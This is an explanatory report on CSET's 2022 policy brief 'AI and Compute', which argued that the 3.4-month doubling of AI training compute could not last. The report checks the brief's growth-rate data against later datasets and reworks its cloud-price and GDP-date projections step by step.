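# CSET's 2022 argument that AI training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months

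## What the brief claimed, and the terms needed to follow it

*AI and Compute* (2022), by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, is a policy brief on how long the computation used to train the largest AI models could keep doubling about every 3.4 months, as it had since 2012. Lohn and Musser calculated that, at that pace, training a single model would soon cost more than any company or government could pay. They concluded that the growth had to slow within a few years, if it was not slowing already. They advised policymakers who want to promote AI to invest in researchers' skills as well as in machines.

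The brief came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. CSET opened in early 2019 to advise policymakers on how new technologies affect security. Its main funder at the time was the foundation Open Philanthropy, and CSET's funding for 2019 to 2025 totalled more than $100 million. Lohn has a doctorate in electrical engineering and previously worked at the RAND Corporation, and Musser has a degree in government, according to their staff biographies, CSET's *Andrew Lohn* and CSET's *Micah Musser*. Both belonged to CSET's CyberAI Project, which mainly studies AI in cyber attack and defence. The project also studies financing, chips and algorithms to anticipate where AI is heading, according to USCC's *Drew Lohn Bio* (2026), on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's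 site. That probably explains why a cybersecurity group wrote about the price of computation.

The brief's cover carries two dates, December 2021 and January 2022. January 2022 is usually given as the publication date, but December 2021 is the better guide to the numbers, because Lohn and Musser used cloud prices from November 2021 and opened many of their other web sources on 4 December. The brief came out most of a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lohn and Musser thank Jared Kaplan, Deepak Narayanan and Neil Thompson, among others, for comments, and they cite a technical paper led by each of the three. The brief takes its main title, and the trend it examines, from *AI and compute* (2018), a post in which OpenAI measured how fast the computation used by the largest models was growing.

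The main text is about 25 pages long. After a primer on hardware, Lohn and Musser estimate what the trend would cost under two simplifying assumptions, that the price of computation stays the same and that anyone willing to pay can get the chips. They then drop these assumptions one at a time. They also discuss the difficulty of making thousands of chips work on one model, and end by considering where progress might come from instead and what governments should do about it.

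### Measuring a training run

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these parameters step by step as it works through example data. A training run is the single computation that produces the finished model, and compute is the number of arithmetic operations in that run. This count excludes earlier trial runs, the work of generating and preparing the data, and inference, which is the use of the finished model.

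OpenAI gave two reasons for tracking this quantity. First, compute is easier to measure than the other two drivers of AI progress, better algorithms and data. Second, its researchers thought the compute used to train a single model was more likely than the speed of one chip or the size of the biggest data centre to reflect how powerful the best models are.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) gives the same definition. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means something else, namely FLOP per second, which is a speed. A machine that runs at one petaFLOPS performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a petaFLOPS-day is the work it gets through in a day:

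10¹⁵ operations per second × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

OpenAI rounds this to 10²⁰ and compares the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time to get an amount. It counts each addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever the precision of the numbers. This convention matters somewhat for prices, because chips have recently gained much of their speed by calculating with fewer digits.

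Lohn and Musser's main point of comparison is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Training it took about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, some 600,000 times the compute used to train AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made deep learning popular in 2012. A standard laptop takes about a year to perform one petaFLOPS-day of computation, which implies a speed of roughly 2.7 trillion operations a second. At that speed, training GPT-3 would take more than 3,500 years. The hundredth-fastest supercomputer of June 2021, at 4.1 petaFLOPS, would take almost two and a half years, and Japan's Fugaku, then the fastest in the world at 442 petaFLOPS, would take a little over eight days.

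Developers do this work on accelerators, chips much better suited to the arithmetic of machine learning than a computer's central processor. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first designed to draw video game graphics. Others, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), were designed for AI. In a large system, central processors manage the accelerators, and fast connections carry data between the chips.

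The cloud price of a training run is the cost of renting accelerators for the hours it takes, from a service such as Google Cloud or Amazon Web Services. The rent also covers the provider's building, cooling and maintenance staff. If the developer owns the chips, the run instead has an amortised cost, which is the share of the chips' purchase price that it uses up. Price-performance is the amount of compute that one dollar buys. Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised speed that training achieves. It is always below 100 per cent, so a run costs more than the advertised speed suggests. Cost projections also require an assumed spending limit, the most that anyone would pay for one training run.

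The last term is the doubling time, the time in which an exponentially growing quantity becomes twice as large. If the largest run today takes C₀ and the doubling time is T months, then the largest run t months from now takes

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T)

If compute doubles every 3.4 months, it grows by a factor of about 11.5 a year, which OpenAI gives as roughly ten. Moore's law, the observation that the computing power of a chip tends to double every two years, corresponds to a factor of 1.4 a year. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, while doubling every two years multiplies it by less than six.

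The trendline is OpenAI's fitted curve, which doubles every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser extended it beyond the years OpenAI had measured. It describes only the most compute-intensive models of their time. Most AI projects, including some famous ones, are much smaller. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took a few weeks on 16 TPUs and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars.

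### Extending the trend until it fails

Lohn and Musser assume the trendline continues, calculate what the required compute would cost at each date, and look for when that cost becomes absurd. Their main result is that, at constant cloud prices, a single training run on the trendline would cost more than the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States by June 2026. Nobody will spend that much on one model, so growth must slow before then.

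This kind of argument sets a latest possible date for a trend to end. It does not predict what a model will cost in 2026, and the authors call spending on that scale highly unlikely. It also does not show how fast compute will grow afterwards. Doubling every six months and doubling every two years are both consistent with the argument, but after five years the faster rate would lead to models trained with about 180 times as much compute as the slower one.

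The GDP date is also later than the authors' own estimate. They expect the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, because they think it unlikely that anyone would soon pay even a small fraction of GDP for one model. Their estimate depends on a judgement about spending limits, while the GDP date requires hardly any judgement.

The trendline is so steep that even a large error in the assumed price of compute has little effect on the result. If compute were ten times cheaper than Lohn and Musser assumed, training costs would reach the same level 3.3 doublings later, or about eleven months. The doubling time matters much more. If compute doubled every six months, the same tenfold saving would delay costs by twenty months, and each stage of their rise towards GDP would take longer in the same proportion.

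Cost is one of three reasons the brief gives for expecting a slowdown. Another is the limited supply of AI chips, since even a developer with enough money cannot buy chips that factories have not made. The third is the difficulty of training a single model across many processors, which must constantly pass results to one another and can end up waiting in what the brief calls traffic jams. The brief acknowledges that experts disagree about which problem is most pressing, but considers it almost certain that developers cannot manage all three well enough to keep up the old pace.

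The projection to June 2026, the best-known number in the brief, is based only on cost. Lohn and Musser make a separate, rougher estimate for chips, which points to the end of 2025. They give no date for the coordination of processors, even though they describe it as arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Cost was the easiest obstacle to calculate, but not necessarily the first that developers would meet.

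### Three separate claims

It is easy to run together several conclusions that rest on different evidence:

- The 3.4-month doubling of the largest training runs cannot last.
- Its end is at most a few years away and may already have begun.
- Progress in AI will therefore depend more on algorithms, applications and talent, and less on raw growth in compute.

The safest of these claims is that the doubling cannot last, but it is of little use to a policymaker on its own, because every exponential trend in a finite economy eventually ends. Lohn and Musser explain in a note that they use "unsustainable" to mean only that the trend cannot continue. They treat carbon emissions from training as a side issue.

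The brief's testable claim is about timing, and growth at the old pace into 2026 would have refuted it. The extrapolation supports a limit of a few more years on that pace, but it cannot show that a slowdown had already begun. As evidence of a slowdown, the authors cite recent models, including GPT-3, that fell below the trendline.

Both conclusions allow for further growth in compute. Lohn and Musser believed that future models would use more of it, and they expected the trend to "slow rather than end abruptly". They estimated that a model with a hundred times the parameters of GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, more than 120 times GPT-3's compute, and cost about $200 million. One with 100 trillion parameters would cost over $2 billion, which they considered well within the means of a nation-state. Compute has since grown more slowly than the trendline, but still very fast.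 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a fivefold increase a year, or a doubling time of a little over five months.

The claim about algorithms, applications and talent needs further premises, because compute could grow at half the old rate, or less, and still contribute more to progress than anything else. Lohn and Musser's own figures are consistent with that possibility. They report that between 2012 and 2018 better algorithms cut the operations needed to match AlexNet to one twenty-fifth, a halving about every 15 or 16 months, while the compute of the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold. They infer that compute had generally been the larger factor in performance, and they doubt that algorithms can improve fast enough to make up for a slowdown. Those premises equally support the conclusion that AI progress as a whole would slow, or that developers would compete even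 harder for the compute they could still afford.

Lohn and Musser argue for a change of direction mostly through examples. AlphaFold had shown that a method designed for one scientific problem could succeed on a small budget. OpenAI had not yet produced a successor to GPT-3 and appeared to have turned to adapting that model for products such as Codex, a program that writes code. Lohn and Musser expected more work of both kinds. Talent matters to their argument because more efficient algorithms, and better ways of spreading a training run over many processors, require expertise that buying more chips does not supply. They word this part more cautiously than the rest, writing that progress will "likely" rely on such work and that the reorientation away from compute will be "partial".

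## Choosing the growth rate: where the 3.4-month doubling came from and whether it still held

The brief takes its growth rate from an OpenAI post of 16 May 2018 by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. The projection depends more on this rate than on the price of compute, so it matters how they arrived at it and whether compute was still growing that fast when the brief came out.

### Fifteen models and a straight line

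Their chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows fifteen models from 2012 to 2017. Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate, and fitted a single line through them. Each step up the chart's logarithmic vertical axis multiplies compute by the same factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. The best fit gave a doubling time of 3.43 months. OpenAI first rounded this to 3.5 and later to 3.4, as a copy of the original wording kept by the research group AI Impacts shows.

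The line is drawn through a selection of prominent models, not just the largest of their time. The chart includes DQN, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, which needed only 0.000027 petaFLOPS-days in 2013, about a two-hundredth of what AlexNet had used the year before. A point that low near the start of the series makes the line steeper.

Amodei and Hernandez estimated compute in two ways. When a paper described the model in enough detail, they counted the operations needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation, usually 33 per cent for GPUs.

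AlexNet's developers published enough for both methods. They reported training for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, each with an advertised speed of 0.00158 petaFLOPS. The estimate from chip time is then

2 cards × 0.00158 petaFLOPS × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaFLOPS-days

To count operations instead, one starts from the roughly 0.75 billion multiply-add steps that the network needs for one image. Each step counts as two operations. Training takes about three times as much work as simply running the network, because the computer must also work backwards through it to find out how to adjust each parameter. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes through the whole set, the total is

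1.2 × 10⁶ images × 90 passes × 0.75 × 10⁹ steps × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP ≈ 0.0056 petaFLOPS-days

OpenAI gives 0.0058 and 0.0054, presumably because it rounded at different points. The two methods do not always give such close results. For Neural Architecture Search, a project in which one network designs others, counting operations gives 22 petaFLOPS-days and using chip time gives 31. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, and in most cases they also checked their estimate with the model's developers.

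AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017, is at the top of the chart. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), an early study of how long the growth could continue, estimates that AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaFLOPS-days. That is about 320,000 times AlexNet's total, in line with the increase of more than 300,000-fold that OpenAI reported. AlexNet dates from September 2012, 61 months earlier, and the increase amounts to 18.3 doublings, so these two models alone imply a doubling every 3.3 months. If both estimates were wrong by as much as a factor of three, in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between 2.8 and 4.0 months.

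Errors of the size OpenAI allowed for therefore do not undermine the result. The choice of models and the assumptions behind particular points matter more. For example, Google's translation system of September 2016 is on the chart at 79 petaFLOPS-days. Amodei and Hernandez got that figure by multiplying the compute for the run described in Google's paper by about 32, because the production version had used far more data. From AlexNet to the translation system, compute doubled every 3.5 months with the multiplier and every 5.5 months without it.

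Most of the growth came from using more chips at once. Most results between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and large projects in the next two years used 10 to 100. One estimate for Neural Architecture Search assumes 800 GPUs running for 28 days. OpenAI later calculated that compute had doubled only about every two years before 2012. Part of the faster growth after that was a one-time gain, as developers moved from a pair of gaming cards to hundreds of data-centre chips, catching up with hardware that already existed.

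### GPT-3 fell below the line

OpenAI's data end in December 2017, so Lohn and Musser had to rely on other evidence for the four years after that. Their account of those years is inconsistent. They write in their introduction that the doubling "continued more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3". A few pages later they report that training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, when the trendline for its release date was at 20,000. GPT-3's training compute was therefore below the trend by a factor of 5.5, or about eight months behind at the old rate.

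Lohn and Musser's other piece of evidence is an estimate by Nvidia researchers that training a hypothetical trillion-parameter model would take 42,000 petaFLOPS-days. In October 2021 the same developers announced Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, but did not disclose how long they had trained it, so Lohn and Musser used the trillion-parameter estimate as a stand-in. A model of that size released in October 2021 would have been a year behind the trendline, which had by then reached nearly 600,000 petaFLOPS-days. Megatron-Turing NLG had about half as many parameters and probably needed less compute, so it was probably even further behind.

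Compute grew more slowly than the 3.4-month trend, but a gap of 5.5 times looks small on a chart that covers so many powers of ten, so it is easy to see how the claim of an uninterrupted trend came about. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post, also treats GPT-3 as a sign that the trend held steady, because the model reached the predicted range of thousands of petaFLOPS-days. But the 600,000-fold rise from AlexNet to GPT-3 is 19.2 doublings in the 92 months to May 2020, an average of one every 4.8 months. Had compute doubled every 3.4 months throughout, it would have grown about 140 million-fold.

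GPT-3's shortfall of 5.5 times looks modest only because the brief's trendline runs so low. Traced backwards from 20,000 petaFLOPS-days at the same rate, the line passes through only about 35 in October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero used 1,860. AlphaGo Zero was therefore about fifty times above the line, or more than a year and a half ahead of it. The largest models should usually lie above a line fitted through prominent models of all sizes, but GPT-3 fell below it despite using more compute than any other model of 2020.

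### A standstill after 2017, or slower growth

Alex Lyzhov had noticed the shortfall months before Lohn and Musser. In a 2021 Alignment Forum post, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, he argued that the trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it. He added his own estimates for recent large experiments to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Returning to the trend would have required training a model with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which he thought would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

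Comparing each record with the next suits the brief's question about the largest runs, but it makes the answer depend on very few models. Lyzhov's count starts from AlphaGo Zero. If that program was exceptionally large for its time, the following years will look like a standstill even if most developers were still scaling up quickly. He also had to leave out experiments whose developers had not published enough detail.

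In February 2022, a month after the brief, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues published a much larger dataset in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They collected training compute estimates for 123 notable models going back to 1952, using OpenAI's two methods and counting only the final training run. To estimate the uncertainty in each doubling time, they refitted the trend to 1,000 random resamples of the models, each time multiplying every estimate by a random factor between a half and two.

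They also divided the recent models into large-scale and regular-scale. Large-scale models, such as AlphaGo and GPT-3, are those from late 2015 onwards whose compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for their time on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the results most relevant to the brief.

| Period | Models | Number of models | Doubling time (months) | 95 per cent interval (months) |
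|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| September 2012 to December 2017 | Regular-scale | 24 | 4.5 | 3.2 to 7.8 |
| September 2015 to December 2017 | Large-scale | 7 | 3.0 | 2.1 to 3.5 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | Regular-scale | 47 | 4.2 | 3.1 to 6.0 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | Large-scale | 15 | 8.7 | 5.4 to 14.6 |
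| September 2012 to February 2022 | All | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.8 |
| 2016 to 2022 | Large-scale | 19 | 10.7 | 7.9 to 25.6 |

For the period OpenAI studied, the larger dataset confirms OpenAI's result. With twice as many models, Sevilla and colleagues got a doubling time of 3.7 months instead of 3.4, well within the margin of error. Their summary, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), makes this easy to miss because it compares a doubling time of about six months with OpenAI's 3.4 and mentions that the new dataset is about ten times larger. Sevilla and colleagues explain in an appendix that the difference doesn't come from the extra data, since either the additional years or the separation of large-scale models is enough to account for it.

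The most important figures for the brief are those for large-scale models after 2017. Their training compute doubled every 8.7 months, and even the fast end of the interval, 5.4 months, is much slower than the 3.4-month trendline. The result for all models in those years is less clear. Its interval just includes 3.4 months, so a reader looking only at that slope might conclude that little had changed.

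However, the slope doesn't show the drop in compute between the two periods. The line fitted to the earlier period ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, while the line for the later period starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. Because of this drop, the doubling time for the whole decade, 5.7 months, is longer than for either period. The drop probably reflects the mix of models more than any actual cut in compute, since the first period ends with a cluster of enormous Go programs and the second contains many smaller projects.

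### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues offer two interpretations. In the first, training compute followed a single trend, doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. If so, OpenAI's rate was right for its period but later went out of date.

The other is that a new group of very large corporate projects split off from the main trend in late 2015, using a hundred to a thousand times more compute. Compute for regular-scale models kept growing at about the same rate, doubling every 4.5 months up to 2017 and every 4.2 months after that. OpenAI's line was steeper because it ran from ordinary models in the early years to exceptionally large ones at the end. On this view, the 3.4-month figure partly reflected the arrival of a new kind of project, and there was no reason to expect that jump to repeat every few months.

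Sevilla and colleagues prefer the second interpretation because it better predicts what happened after 2017, when the single trend failed, as Lyzhov had found. It also fits a sudden increase in spending. They cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar, a 2019 program that played the video game StarCraft, and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

They are not confident that the two groups are distinct, though. They first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a threshold that would reproduce that selection. Other reasonable thresholds give similar doubling times for the large-scale group, from 10.3 to 11.6 months. This makes the slower growth at the top more credible, but it does not settle whether the models form two separate populations or one with a wide spread.

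AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, complicate both interpretations because they used so much compute that they may be outliers. AlphaGo Zero was at the end of the series in 2018, where an unusually high point makes the fitted line steeper. In a series of large models that continues to 2022, it is near the beginning and makes the line flatter. The two programs could therefore have exaggerated both the speed of growth before 2018 and the slowdown after it.

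Sevilla and colleagues checked this with record-setting models, those that used more compute than any earlier one. For 2016 to 2022, with both Go programs included, they describe the doubling time as one year, although it is 8.5 months in their table. Without the Go programs it is 7.5 months, and the remaining models fit the trend much more closely. For 2009 to 2016 they found 7.2 months, but that figure comes from only seven models, and its interval, 3.1 to 11.9 months, is too wide to exclude OpenAI's 3.4 months. Leaving out the Go programs therefore removes most of the slowdown between the two periods, but the resulting steady doubling about every seven months is still only about half OpenAI's rate.

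The objection is weaker against OpenAI's fit. AlphaGo Master is not on OpenAI's chart, and Google's translation system already fit a 3.5-month doubling time a year before AlphaGo Zero, if one accepts the multiplier. The objection matters more for the 300,000-fold increase, which compares AlexNet directly with AlphaGo Zero.

### The effect on the brief's claims

Whichever interpretation is right, the largest runs were probably no longer doubling every 3.4 months when Lohn and Musser wrote, so their claim that this pace could not last was correct but late. They wrote that the slowdown "may have already begun", but the evidence supports the stronger statement that the largest runs had stopped keeping pace about three years earlier. CSET later came close to saying this in its *Summary of Scaling AI*, which describes steep growth through most of the 2010s and apparently slower growth at the start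 of the 2020s.

A slowdown does not show that the brief was right about the causes. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that growth in large-scale models may have slowed because of the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building systems for very large runs, and limited budgets. These possible causes closely match the three obstacles in the brief. But Sevilla and colleagues also mention that companies may have kept their largest models secret, and that the slowdown might be noise because there are so few data points.

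Using OpenAI's published growth rate mainly weakens the brief's dates. The rate was a reasonable choice for showing that the trend must break, but predicting when developers will run out of money requires the actual growth rate. Epoch AI concluded that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure had overestimated the pace of growth by about a factor of two. A doubling time of 5.7 months would make the brief's timetable 1.7 times as long, and one of 10.7 months would make it more than three times as long. Either would delay the date at which projected training costs reach GDP by years.

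The projection also starts too high. Lohn and Musser's trendline passed one million petaFLOPS-days at the end of 2021, but the fit by Sevilla and colleagues puts record-setting models at about 10²⁴ FLOP in early 2022, or less than 12,000 petaFLOPS-days. The projection therefore begins with a model more than eighty times larger than the likely record.

Lohn and Musser could not have used a dataset that appeared after their brief, but Lyzhov's post was already public. Their own figures for AlexNet and GPT-3 also give a doubling time of 4.8 months. They could have run a second projection at that rate, starting from GPT-3's actual compute.

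## Turning compute into dollars and dates: the projection worked step by step

Turning the trendline into dates requires a price for compute, a starting cost and a formula. Lohn and Musser published their calculations in a GitHub repository, AI_and_compute_2022, but the brief contains enough numbers to repeat the projection on a pocket calculator.

### The price of a petaFLOPS-day

Lohn and Musser based their price on Google's TPU v3, one of the most cost-efficient accelerators advertised at the time, and got similar results with the best GPUs. Google rented out the TPU v3 in devices of four chips with two cores each. The advertised speed was 420 teraflops, or 420 trillion operations a second, as InfoQ (2021) reported. Sverdlik (2019), in *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud*, gave a price of $32 an hour for 32 cores, which works out at $8 an hour for an eight-core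 device. One petaFLOPS-day then takes

8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP ÷ 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 206,000 seconds ≈ 57 hours

and costs

57.1 hours × $8 ≈ $457

The brief gives these results as about 57 hours and $450. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, so training it on TPUs would have cost about $1.65 million. The larger model that the trendline predicted for the same date would have cost $9.4 million. The model it predicted for the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million.

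Lohn and Musser write in a footnote that about $4.6 million is probably more accurate than their own, lower figure for GPT-3. They say they chose low prices to avoid overstating how fast costs were rising. The $4.6 million figure comes from Li's 2020 blog post *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, published on the site of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Li divided GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by the speed of a single Nvidia V100 GPU, taken as 28 teraflops, and got 355 years of computing, which would cost about $4.6 million at Lambda's price of $1.50 an hour.

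The footnote attributes the difference to low prices and the assumption of 100 per cent utilisation. But Li made no explicit allowance for utilisation either. The V100's tensor cores, which are circuits designed for AI arithmetic, have a theoretical speed of 112 teraflops. Li expected real training runs to gain much less from them than that, and used 28 teraflops, twice the chip's ordinary speed with 32-bit numbers. This amounts to assuming that training reaches a quarter of the tensor cores' theoretical speed. At the full 112 teraflops, the same GPU would have trained GPT-3 for about $1.2 million, less than the TPU price. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in how much of a chip's advertised speed they assume a developer can use, and much less in rental prices.

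### From a price to a date

If the price of compute stays constant, the cost of a model on the trendline doubles every 3.4 months, just as its compute does. The time until that cost reaches a given limit is

months to the limit = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ starting cost)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. With a starting value of $457 million at the end of December 2021, this formula reproduces all four dates in the brief. The intermediate steps in the table were calculated for this report.

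| Limit | Amount | Doublings needed | Months from end of 2021 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US laser fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | 2.9 | 10.0 | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle | $13.25 billion | 4.9 | 16.5 | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of today's GDP | $450 billion | 9.9 | 33.8 | October 2024 |
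| US GDP | $26.3 trillion | 15.8 | 53.8 | June 2026 |

You can check the Apollo date without a logarithm. Going from $450 million to $450 billion is a thousandfold increase, which takes ten doublings, or 34 months at 3.4 months each.

Lohn and Musser assumed that GDP would grow by 3 per cent a year from its 2019 level of about $21.4 trillion, reaching about $26.3 trillion in mid-2026. On the trendline, the growth rate barely affects the date when the training cost passes GDP. That date is June 2026 with 3 per cent growth, May with no growth after 2019, and July with 5 per cent growth, the fastest rate they considered.

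### Falling prices

Chips usually improve, so a constant price is a pessimistic assumption. Suppose that price-performance doubles every P months. Compute on the trendline grows by 1/3.4 doublings a month, but the price of each operation falls by 1/P doublings a month. The cost of a model therefore doubles every

1 ÷ (1/3.4 − 1/P) months

If price-performance doubles every four years (P = 48), the cost doubles every 3.66 months. If it doubles every two years (P = 24), the cost doubles every 3.96 months. The cost passes GDP after nearly 16 doublings, at the end of October 2026 in the four-year case and in late March 2027 in the two-year case.

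Lohn and Musser give slightly later dates, November 2026 and May 2027, probably because prices start to fall earlier in their calculation. If the decline begins at the start of 2021 instead of the end, the formula gives late November 2026 and late May 2027, which match theirs. GDP growth doesn't explain the gap, because the sums here already include it, and the extra months of growth add less than a week.

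By CSET's figures, even a rapid fall in prices would extend the trend by only eleven months. CSET adds in an endnote that if compute per dollar doubled every year, the cost would still exceed GDP by the end of the decade. The formula gives 2028 as the date. Cheaper chips could sustain the trend only if compute per dollar doubled every few months, almost as fast as training compute itself.

The brief's evidence on actual prices is mixed. To support the constant-price case, Lohn and Musser compared archived cloud price lists and found that Amazon's GPU prices had not changed since 2017 and that Google's, with one minor exception, had not changed since 2019. But this shows only that renting the same hardware had not become cheaper. Customers may still get more compute for their money when a new chip comes out.

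CSET's report compared Nvidia's A100 GPU, released in 2020, with the V100 of 2017 and found that the A100 offered only 5 per cent more FLOPS per dollar. Advertised speeds for the V100 range from 14 to 16.4 teraflops, so the gain is anywhere from almost nothing to about 18 per cent, depending on which speed one uses.

A bigger problem is that this comparison uses speeds for 32-bit numbers. Developers, including GPT-3's, had moved much of their training to 16-bit numbers, which chips process faster. The TPU speed behind the brief's $450 is also for a 16-bit format, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v3*. The evidence for flat prices therefore omits a gain from lower precision that the starting price already includes.

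Lohn and Musser acknowledge that lower precision had let Nvidia's newest processor, the A100, train models two to three times faster than the V100 of 2017. Renting an A100 from Google cost about 19 per cent more than renting a V100. Compute per dollar would then have risen by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.5 in three years, doubling every 2.2 to 4 years. That is close to the range they used in their falling-price cases, which makes those cases more realistic than the constant-price one. But they warn that developers cannot keep cutting precision without making their models worse, so these gains may not continue.

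Lohn and Musser report that compute per dollar had doubled about every 2.3 years since the 1940s, but only every three to five years over the previous decade. They had little confidence in these figures and describe much of the data as outdated or of dubious quality. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) support the faster end of this range in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They use an improvement of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year for machine-learning GPUs, or a doubling about every 2.2 years. This rate is for 32-bit arithmetic, and they note that one-time gains from lower precision would make it faster.

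Google's next chip, the TPU v4, was more than twice as fast as the v3 but offered only about 1.4 times the peak speed per dollar, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU*. With compute doubling every 3.4 months, that saving would delay the date when training reaches any given cost by less than two months.

### The remaining pricing assumptions

Full utilisation is the least realistic assumption in the brief. Lohn and Musser themselves note that AI researchers generally expect to get at most 30 to 50 per cent of a chip's advertised speed in practice. At those rates, a training run costs 2 to 3.3 times as much as in their projection, and the cost passes GDP three to six months earlier.

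Even the advertised speed is not entirely certain. Google Cloud lists 123 teraflops for each TPU v3 chip, or 492 for a four-chip device, rather than 420. The higher figure would cut the price of a petaFLOPS-day to about $390 but move the GDP date by less than a month.

Using cloud prices has the opposite effect, because developers who own their chips usually pay less. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of training leading models both ways. For owned hardware, they assumed that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value each year as better ones appear, and added the value lost during each training run to the cost of servers, networking and energy. The cloud estimates were about twice as high on average. Halving the cost delays the GDP date by 3.4 months.

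Lohn and Musser defend their use of cloud prices because cloud providers have fairly narrow margins and most major AI projects had rented their compute. But large customers rarely pay the list price. In 2019, Sverdlik reported, Google discounted a 32-core TPU slice by 37 per cent for a one-year commitment and 55 per cent for a three-year commitment. Lohn and Musser mention such discounts in a note but doubt that they help much, because developers gain more from using many chips at once than from training for longer.

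The discounts still seem relevant because of Google's rental terms. According to Google Cloud's undated price list, *Cloud TPU pricing*, customers could not combine single devices on one workload. Larger jobs required connected groups of TPUs, which customers could rent only with a one- or three-year commitment or a temporary evaluation quota. A single device would have taken more than 23 years to train GPT-3, even at full speed. The $8 hourly rate is therefore useful as a unit price, but nobody could have trained a model of that size by renting single devices at that rate. Google also charged separately for the ordinary computer needed to connect to a TPU, which the brief's $450 appears to leave out.

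The amortised cost can also understate the financial obstacle. It is calculated on the assumption that the chips will have other uses after the run, but a developer who buys them must first raise the money for the whole system. Cottier and colleagues found that buying the hardware costs ten to a hundred times as much as the amortised share for one run. For GPT-4, they estimate $800 million for the hardware and $40 million for the run, including energy. If the upfront sum is what stops developers, growth on the trendline reaches any given limit about one to two years sooner than the amortised cost suggests.

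Finally, the brief counts only the cost of the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total development, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and later adjustments to the model, takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of that run, which would bring the GDP date forward by one to seven months. They also found that research staff, including their shares in the company, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of four well-known models. Including salaries could nearly double the cost of a model like GPT-3. Salaries would matter much less for the trillion-dollar models at the end of the projection, because using a thousand times as much compute wouldn't require a thousand times as many researchers.

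Some of these corrections cancel out. Allowing for realistic utilisation, owned chips and development compute together raises the cost by a factor of 1.2 to 6.7. This makes the GDP date one to nine months earlier, between September 2025 and about the start of June 2026. Lohn and Musser were therefore right to call their price conservative, although falling prices could offset most or all of the increase.

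### A slower growth rate moves the date by years

If compute doubles every 3.4 months, a tenfold error in price shifts the date by only about eleven months. An error in the doubling time has a much larger effect because it applies to each of the more than 22 doublings between GPT-3's $4.6 million training cost and US GDP.

The next table shows when the cost of a training run would pass GDP, starting from GPT-3 in May 2020. The dates are this report's own calculations, not figures from the brief. Like the brief, they assume that GDP grows by 3 per cent a year from its 2019 level. The slower rates come from Sevilla and colleagues, who found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months for all models from 2012 to 2022 and every 10.7 months for large-scale models from 2016 to 2022.

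| Doubling time of compute | Constant price | Constant price, ten times lower | Compute per dollar doubles every 4 years | Compute per dollar doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | October 2026 | September 2027 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 5.7 months | 2031 | 2032 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 10.7 months | 2040 | 2044 | 2047 | 2058 |

Starting from a real model instead of the trendline makes little difference at the old growth rate. GPT-3 falls below the trendline, which delays the GDP date by more than eight months, but the more realistic price of $4.6 million brings it forward by five months. The result is October 2026, less than four months after the date the brief projects.

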